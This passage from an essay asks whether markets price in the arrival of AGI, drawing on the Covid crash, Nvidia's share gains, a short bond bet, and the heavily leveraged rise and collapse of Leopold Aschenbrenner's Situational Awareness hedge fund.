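Shulman also wrote that financial analysts almost never discussed AGI, let alone estimated its probability or the profits it would bring. They discuss it now. In 2026 the Bank for International Settlements published a scenario in which AI makes growth explode, and Federal Reserve officials disagreed about how AI would affect interest rates. Jane Street, a large trading firm, invests in Situational Awareness, according to NDTV's *He Was Called The "Nostradamus" Of AI, Then His Fund Lost Billions*.

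*The tables have turned on AI sceptics*, a sceptic's forum post, says that most professional investors and analysts either see a bubble or expect useful but narrow AI, and that only a small minority expect AGI soon. Investors who have considered AGI and rejected it may still be wrong, but it is no longer plausible that most investors have never heard the argument.

Investors can also pay attention and still react late to exponential growth, as they did with Covid-19. China locked down Wuhan on January 23, 2020, and the World Health Organization declared an international emergency a week later. Yet the S&P 500 rose to a record on February 19, then fell 34% in less than five weeks. People who had extrapolated the growth in infections had almost a month to sell near the top.

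Investors' slow reaction to Covid looks more foolish in hindsight than it did at the time, because swine flu and Ebola had caused similar alarm without doing shares lasting harm. The S&P 500 was at a new record by August 18, 2020, so selling in January helped only those who also bought back in time. Investors were also slow to react to Covid only briefly, whereas they would have to have been wrong about AGI for years. An error could last that long because nobody can yet check a forecast for 2036, while predictions about infections that double every few days can soon be checked.

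Investors seemed to react much faster in February 2026, when shares fell as Citrini's fictional memo about white-collar job losses spread. In the memo, companies that lost customers cut costs by using even more AI, so output kept growing while wages almost vanished. Citrini called this "ghost GDP". Halperin told the Mercatus Center that shareholders have to look far ahead because the payments they are buying are, on average, 10 or 20 years away.

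But the memo contained a story and no new facts about AI. If investors had already worked out what mass automation would do to profits, it should have made little difference. The story wasn't especially sound, either. The economist Alex Imas tested it in several formal models and, according to David Beckworth's summary, found that it needed extreme assumptions. If the memo did cause the fall, either investors were paying attention to AI but had no settled view of its effects, or they sold because they expected others to sell.

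### Two bets since January 2023

One test of the mispricing claim is how much a bet on it would have earned. At the end of 2022, when the 30-year real yield was 1.6%, a bond paying an inflation-adjusted $100 in 30 years cost about $62. By September 24, 2026, real yields were about 2.95% and the bond had just over 26 years left, so it cost about $47 in 2022 dollars. Someone who had sold it short would have gained about 25% of the sum sold, or 6% a year after inflation. This leaves out the fee for borrowing the bond and assumes that the $62 from the sale only kept pace with inflation. Short sellers put up only part of the sum themselves, so the return on their own money could have been much higher, as could the loss if yields had fallen.

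So the bet paid, but it would have paid just as well if yields had risen only because of government deficits and war.

Some chip shares did far better. Nvidia's rose from $14.61 at the end of 2022, adjusted for a later split, to $186.50 at the end of 2025, almost 13 times as much. The S&P 500 rose 78% over the same three years, before dividends. The choice of chipmaker mattered, though, since Intel's shares lost about a quarter of their value in the first two of those years.

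Nvidia's quarterly revenue rose about as sharply as its shares, from about $6 billion in the quarter that ended in January 2023 to $96 billion in a quarter this summer. To profit, an investor had to foresee that companies would buy a great many chips, but not that machines would ever do most cognitive labour.

A large gain doesn't prove that the original price was wrong. Suppose a share will be worth $100 if there is an AI boom and $5 if there isn't, and the true chance of a boom is 10%. The right price is $14.50, yet anyone who pays it will make almost seven times their money if the boom comes. Nvidia had repeated good news, which is harder to attribute to luck. Its shares had already more than tripled by the end of 2023, and they almost quadrupled again over the next two years. Investors probably underestimated the demand for AI chips more than once.

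### Situational Awareness

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the most famous bet on fast AI progress. In 2024 he published the essay *Situational Awareness*, then founded a hedge fund of the same name despite having no investing experience. Stephen Witt of the New Yorker, quoted in *On Leopold Aschenbrenner* (Varun, 2026), credits the essay with several correct predictions, including that spending on AI infrastructure would rival the American defence budget by 2027 and that AI would hurt traditional software companies.

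The fund made its first sale to investors in November 2024 and had raised $1.76 billion from 93 of them by March 2026, according to *Situational Awareness LP* (2026), a blogger's review of its filings. Varun gives its returns for 2025, and Brown those for the first half of 2026. The latest figure comes from a November 24 letter to investors, which Dina (2026) describes in *Aschenbrenner investor letter sees ‘full-on superintelligence in 2028’*.

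| Period | Return | Value of $100 invested at the start of April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| April to June 2025 | 67% | $167 |
| July to September 2025 | 33% | $222 |
| October to December 2025 | 56% | $346 |
| January to June 2026 | 439% | $1,868 |
| July to September 2026 | −65% | $654 |

Someone who invested in April 2025 had made more than six times their money by the end of September 2026. But someone who invested $100 at the start of July 2026 had only $35 left by then, and would need a 186% gain to get back to $100.

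Aschenbrenner's forecasts did not make it obvious which shares to buy. In March 2026, *Why Leopold Aschenbrenner’s AI hedge fund is betting big on power companies* (Goldman, 2026) described his bets on electricity suppliers and Bitcoin miners. At the end of that month, the fund held put options, which gain value when a share falls, on nearly every major AI chipmaker. The options covered shares worth $8.46 billion, out of total reported positions of $13.68 billion, according to *Every Position in Leopold Aschenbrenner's Q1 2026 13F* (2026). The fund will have paid much less than $8.46 billion for the options, and such filings also leave out debts and most private investments, so the reported figures are a poor guide to how much the fund had at risk.

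*The power couple of AI is getting married in Carmel* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that by July the fund had borrowed three to four dollars for every dollar of its own and concentrated on memory-chip and data-centre companies. A fund that adds $3 of borrowed money to $1 of its own holds $4 of shares, so it loses two-thirds of its capital if their price falls by 17%. Some of these shares fell by 30%. Banks demanded more collateral, Aschenbrenner sold shares to provide it, and the sales pushed prices down further. Rivals who had guessed what he owned sold the same shares short. On July 30 the hedge fund Citadel bought most of his listed shares at more than 10% below their market value, just before some of them recovered, according to The Decoder's *Aschenbrenner's AI thesis could be correct, his timing and leverage were not*. He kept his $5 billion stake in Anthropic. Brown points out that no bank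 would lend against private shares like these, so none could force him to sell them.

Brown uses a formula that John Kelly of Bell Labs published in 1956 to show that the fund had borrowed too much even if its forecasts were excellent. If a portfolio of AI shares returns 40% a year more than cash, with a volatility of 50%, the best holding for long-run growth is 0.40 ÷ 0.50², or $1.60 of shares for each dollar of capital. A fund that held this much would typically grow by 17% in half a year. Above $3.20 per dollar, the fund shrinks in the long run because its gains don't make up for its losses. At $4, it would typically lose about a third of its value every year.

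Brown calculates that a gain of 439% in six months would happen less than once in a century with the best amount of borrowing. On the same assumptions, it would happen about once every five and a half years with $4 of shares per dollar of capital. The return is therefore better evidence of heavy borrowing than of foresight.

Aschenbrenner has since stopped borrowing and suspended short selling. He now expects superintelligence in 2028. He is betting on Anthropic and robots, and expects Nvidia, gold and property to lose value. Insider Monkey's *From Fired Researcher to $13.7 Billion King* names Shulman as a co-founder of the fund, though the fund's website mentions only Aschenbrenner. If Insider Monkey is right, Shulman helped act on the argument he had made on the forum.

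### Reasons to trust prices anyway

Most people who try to beat the market fail, including most professional fund managers. Many funds bet heavily on one idea, and the one that gains 439% makes the news whether the gain came from foresight, luck or heavy borrowing. High profits at AI companies wouldn't show that bond investors are wrong either. Halperin finds it quite plausible that AI will bring a boom like that of the late 1990s, in which AI companies' revenue grows very fast, without anything close to 30% economic growth in the next five years.

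People who forecast fast progress tend to gain from being believed. Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) warned readers of the essay that Aschenbrenner was an AI investor. His wife is chief of staff to Anthropic's chief executive, and Anthropic is one of his fund's largest holdings. On July 24, he told investors about the 439% return and said it seemed a good time to put in more money. Six days later he had to sell to Citadel. AI laboratories need investors too, and OpenAI will find it easier to raise $20 billion from people who think AGI is close.

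A fund manager can profit from a bet that offers clients no gain on average. Suppose a $1 billion fund has an even chance of doubling or losing 80%, and the manager keeps a fifth of any gain. The clients end up with either $1.8 billion or $200 million, which averages out to what they put in. The manager gets either $200 million or nothing. A manager paid this way has good reason to sound confident about AGI and to borrow as much as possible.
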